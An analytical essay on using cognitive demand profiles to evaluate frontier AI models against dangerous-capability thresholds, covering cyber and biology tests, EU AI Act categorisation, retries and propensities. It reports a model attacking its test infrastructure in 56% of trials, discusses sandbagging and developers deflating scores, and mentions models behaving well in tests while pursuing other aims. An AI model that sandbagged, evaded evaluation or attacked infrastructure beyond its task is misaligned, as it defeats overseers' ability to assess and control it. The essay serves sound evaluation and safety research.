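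Recent models have beaten the best human scores on many of Anthropic's tests for automated AI research, so the company didn't run the tests on Mythos 5.1. It relied mainly on its staff's experience with the model and on measures of how fast the company's research was progressing. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, complained that Anthropic was relying on "vibes" to assess another model in this area.

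Cyber thresholds can allow a more direct test. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches the Critical level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark, but OpenAI suspected the model had seen some of the material before, so it built a new test from 20 recent flaws. In expert-led assessments, Astra then found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

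A demand profile can add little to the verdict when a model does what the threshold describes. Before these results, OpenAI had said only that it couldn't rule out critical capabilities. Profiles are more likely to help at that stage, or with a verdict like the one on CB-2, where much of the evidence is a list of weaknesses.

### Matching weaknesses to scales

Several of the weaknesses Anthropic lists for Mythos 5.1 resemble DeLeAn scales. The table gives a rough match.

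| Reported weakness | Closest scale | What the scale leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Rarely offers ideas that the experts lacked | Conceptualisation, learning and abstraction | Originality on problems with no known answer |
| Accepts the user's framing and misses how errors build up over a long project | Critical thinking processes | Planning |
| Occasionally misstates what earlier research found | Verbal comprehension | Checking a remembered claim against its source |
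| Gives estimates without hedging and ignores limits on space and staff | Calibrating knowns and unknowns | Keeping track of uncertainty over months of work |

An evaluator could use such a match to check the tests. If none of the automated tasks rated above 2 for calibrating knowns and unknowns, high scores on them would be no evidence that a new model had overcome the fourth weakness. The evaluator would then know to add tasks that rate higher on that scale.

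It would be riskier to conclude that a model with a high calibration score no longer has the weakness. The ADeLe battery measures calibration with self-contained questions that have right answers. A model could do well on those and still present guesses as facts in a six-month research plan.

### The proponents' case

A co-author of the paper by Zhou and colleagues has argued for using profiles in safety work because asking whether a model is "generally capable" is too vague. On this view, evaluators should ask, for instance, whether it has the metacognitive abilities it would need to behave well in tests while pursuing other aims. They could also profile a deception benchmark to find out whether a high score reflects knowledge of software, skill at planning or an understanding of other minds. Developers could then set caution levels for particular abilities instead of relying on crude proxies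 such as model size.

The co-author adds that rating tasks usually costs much less than running models on them, and admits to being somewhat biased in the method's favour. The co-author sees profiles as a baseline for expert testing and a complement to domain-specific tests, and accepts that well-designed domain benchmarks may have the advantage within one concrete field, a caveat that applies to both biology and cybersecurity.

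*A Systematic Approach to AI Risk Analysis Through Cognitive Capabilities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that analysts list 15 to 50 cognitive capabilities, go through every combination, and ask which risks a system with those capabilities could enable. The analysis starts from capabilities because people who start from a feared outcome tend to find reasons for it. Developers could then watch for worrying combinations before any model can carry out the dangerous task. The author describes the post as an initial version that took 30 to 60 minutes and asks for criticism.

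One difficulty is the number of possible combinations, which is 32,768 for fifteen capabilities and more than a quadrillion for fifty, even if each capability is simply present or absent. The post suggests sharing the work among many people or giving it to AI systems. It also sets knowledge aside, on the grounds that information is harmless unless something can act on it. Leaving it out is a poor fit for CB-2, which is about scarce expertise, much of which is knowledge.

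The current scales also end too low to give an early warning. The strongest models would already have triggered a warning set at level 5, and it couldn't distinguish a model just below CB-2 from one well above it.

Profiles could have a smaller role in deciding when to examine a model more closely. Anthropic restricted access to some of Mythos 5's biology capabilities even though it had judged the model to be below CB-2. *Do AI Biorisk Thresholds Need Intermediate Warning Levels* cites this case and proposes warning levels between the two thresholds, based on how far a model reduces particular bottlenecks. A demand profile could help describe a bottleneck, for example a step that requires rare knowledge but little reasoning. A warning that only leads to more testing can rest on weaker evidence than a decision that a model is safe to release.

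### Two proposals for European regulators

The nearest thing to an official use of ADeLe is a proposal, written for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, for deciding which models count as general-purpose under the EU's AI Act. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring a model's ability in four domains: attention and search; comprehension and expression; conceptualisation, learning and abstraction; and quantitative and logical reasoning. It leaves out all five knowledge scales.

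A regulator would then average the abilities or count how many reach a threshold. The choice of rule matters when a model's abilities are uneven. The table shows the results for an invented model with abilities of 5, 5, 5 and 2 when the threshold is 4.

| Rule | Result | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 4.25 | Yes |
| Geometric mean | 3.98 | No |
| Harmonic mean | 3.64 | No |
| At least three domains reach 4 | Three do | Yes |
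| All four domains reach 4 | Three do | No |

Most of the 15 real models that Burden and colleagues examined are more balanced, so the type of mean makes little difference. GPT-4o, for example, scores 3.90, 3.87 and 3.84 on the three means. The threshold matters more. GPT-4o would narrowly miss a threshold of 4, although Burden and colleagues cite it as an example of a model that this threshold would include. They leave the choice of threshold to the authorities, and their study doesn't represent the Commission's position.

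Averaging across domains makes sense for measuring breadth, but it doesn't give a hazard threshold, because a hazardous task may depend on one or two abilities and the average hides which ones a model has. A specialised chemistry model might be dangerous without counting as general-purpose. Vanschoren similarly argues that a high general capability score doesn't necessarily mean high risk, and that a model below the frontier can still have dangerous tendencies.

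A companion study addresses a different legal category, models with "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines by comparison with the most advanced models. In *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) apply principal component analysis to a table of models and benchmark scores, rather than rating individual questions. This finds the weighted combination of scores that varies most between models, which they interpret as general capability. In their worked example, a regulator would write a model's results on four benchmarks as fractions, multiply each by its weight, add up the products and subtract 5.25. The weights are 2.60 for academic knowledge (MMLU-Pro), 3.27 for expert science questions (GPQA-diamond), 2.30 for mathematics (MATH-level-5) and 1.98 for programming (HumanEval). GPT-4o, the reference model,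 scores 0.99. A model with 75% on academic knowledge, 50% on science, 60% on mathematics and 90% on programming scores about 1.50 and would count as having high-impact capabilities. If its science result fell by 10 points and its mathematics result rose by 14, its total would hardly change, so the score doesn't show what the model is good at.

The weights depend on which models are in the table, and Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating the benchmarks and thresholds every six months. This suits a legal category that depends on what the best models can do. But a model that can replace rare specialists, the concern of CB-2, is dangerous whether or not its competitors can do the same. Demand levels suit such a threshold better in principle, since they don't depend on which other models exist, but someone would still have to show which levels correspond to danger.

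Vanschoren suggests that regulators reserve costly, specific safety tests for models that exceed a general capability threshold or that developers intend for high-risk uses. An ability profile could serve as the first stage, but the judgement about whether a model is hazardous would still depend on the specific tests.

### What retries do to an ability score

A model's ability is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. This is convenient for comparing models, but an attacker may need only one success. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

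A model that succeeds on only 3.4% of attempts has an even chance of succeeding at least once in 20. How much harder a task 20 attempts allow it to solve depends on how steeply its success rate falls as demands rise. On the logistic curve that Zhou and colleagues fit, which has a steepness of 2, 20 attempts give a model an even chance on tasks 1.7 levels harder than a single attempt would. With a steepness of 1, the difference is 3.3 levels. Two models with the same ability could therefore pose quite different risks to a defender, so evaluators should report the steepness as well.

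The calculation assumes that attempts are independent and cost nothing. The next table compares three situations in which a model's average success rate per attempt is 10% and an attacker makes up to 20 attempts.

| Situation | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| Every task has a 10% chance, and attempts are independent | 88% |
| The model always passes one task in ten and never passes the others | 10% |
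| As in the first case, but each failure carries a 10% risk of being caught and stopped | 52% |

Evaluators can't tell the first two situations apart from one run per task, because both give an average of 10%. Real agents seem to fall between the two. For example, METR's GPT-5 agent had mixed results on only about a third of the tasks of similar length. Evaluators need to run each task several times to find out how much retries help.

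An attacker also has to recognise a success. In a cybersecurity task, a flag is clearly right or wrong, so a program can keep retrying. In a laboratory, each attempt may take weeks, and it may be unclear why it failed. An ability score therefore probably understates the danger more in cybersecurity than in biology.

### When measured ability is too low

Measured ability is also too low when evaluators don't get a model's best performance. Better scaffolds have greatly improved some cyber scores. In Anthropic's tests, a group of the company's science fellows found that they needed subject expertise to phrase questions that drew out useful answers. Anthropic says getting the most scientific help from a model is still difficult even for experienced researchers. Someone with more time or skill than the evaluators may therefore find abilities missing from the profile.

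Developers might also want a low score. Hobbhahn and colleagues say a developer could get one by training a model to do worse on the tests or by running the tests badly on purpose. They would ban training on the test questions and use statistical checks and whistleblowers to enforce the ban. If a regulator got a much higher score using the developer's stated method, the regulator's score would count.

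They also expect reputation to discourage cheating, since customers may see a low score as a sign of a poor model. This is plausible for general benchmarks but much less so for hazardous ones, where a low score may be good publicity. This difference gives evaluators a reason to build ability profiles from ordinary questions. A company that wants to look good on mathematics and science would have to accept a high ability profile, which evaluators could then use to spot a suspiciously low result on a hazardous suite.

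For example, suppose forecasts based on a model's ordinary results give it an average 70% chance of passing each task in a suite of 100, but it passes only 45. Chance would almost never produce such a gap. The model may have refused some tasks, the scaffold may have failed, somebody may have lowered the score deliberately, or the forecasts may be wrong for this kind of task. The evaluator can't identify the cause from the gap alone, but has a reason to read the transcripts.

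Anthropic already checks for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. For Mythos 5.1, it sampled 500 transcripts from biological and chemical tests and 300 from cyber tests, and a grader model rated none of them above 1 out of 10 for signs of sandbagging. Forecasts from demand profiles could help evaluators choose which transcripts to check, starting with failures on tasks the model should have found easy. They wouldn't catch a model that also underperformed on the ordinary questions, because its whole profile would be too low.

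### Willingness is a separate quantity

A model may be able to do something harmful but never do it. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* measures a model's tendencies, called propensities, separately from its abilities. A tendency can be too strong or too weak for a task, whereas more ability should never make a task harder. In the paper's example, a model chooses between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option is worth the most on average, at $15. A reckless model would try for the $500, and an overcautious one would take the $10.

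The researchers therefore give each task an ideal band, with a lower limit *l* and an upper limit *u*, on a scale from −3 to +3. A model's propensity is *θ*, and its chance of success is:

*P*(success) = *A* × σ(*a*(*θ* − *l*)) × σ(*a*(*u* − *θ*))

Here *a* is the steepness of the curve's two sides, and *A* rescales the curve so that it reaches 1 in the middle. The researchers increase *a* for narrow bands. In the example, the band for risk aversion runs from −3 to 1. With a basic steepness of 1, a model at −1 always succeeds, one at 1 succeeds 54% of the time, and one at 3 succeeds 4%. If a task has no upper limit, the last factor is 1 and the formula gives an ordinary ability curve.

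The study covers four propensities: preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, seeking company, and answering questions beyond one's knowledge. None of them is a willingness to cause harm. The researchers used prompts to push 12 models towards each extreme, and in most cases the measured propensity closely followed the prompts, with correlations of 0.9 or more. A tendency that a prompt can change is weak protection against misuse, because an attacker can also write prompts. Loss of control is different because the danger comes partly from what the model tends to do without being asked.

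Adding propensities to the 18 demands also improved forecasts on unseen ordinary benchmarks, but only by 0.019 AUROC on average. It didn't significantly improve forecasts on familiar ones. The researchers expect propensities to matter more in long agent tasks, which they haven't yet tested.

For now, developers can learn more about harmful tendencies by setting up situations where a model could misbehave. OpenAI gave its models very hard or impossible hacking tasks in a simulated environment, and an opportunity to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the infrastructure in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. Astra was the more capable attacker, so its ability profile would not have indicated this difference.

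### Which uses are defensible now?

Evaluators can already use demand profiles to audit a suite's coverage. If a biology suite contains 200 questions with high knowledge demands and almost none with high demands for critical thinking, a pass rate of 90% is weak evidence about the model's critical thinking. Evaluators can also use profiles to choose tasks, for example by replacing near-duplicates with pairs that differ mainly in one demand. It is also reasonable to use profiles to flag surprising results, as long as a flag leads to an investigation and not directly to a verdict. In all three cases, people can check the ratings against the tasks, and a wrong rating mostly wastes time.

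Using profiles to clear a model, or writing a threshold as a set of levels, would need much stronger evidence. Someone would have to show that models above those levels can do the dangerous work and that models below them can't, even with retries, good tools and expert users. There are too few cases to show where the boundary lies on 18 scales. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), for example, describes GPT-6 Astra, released in September, as the company's first model at the Critical cyber level.
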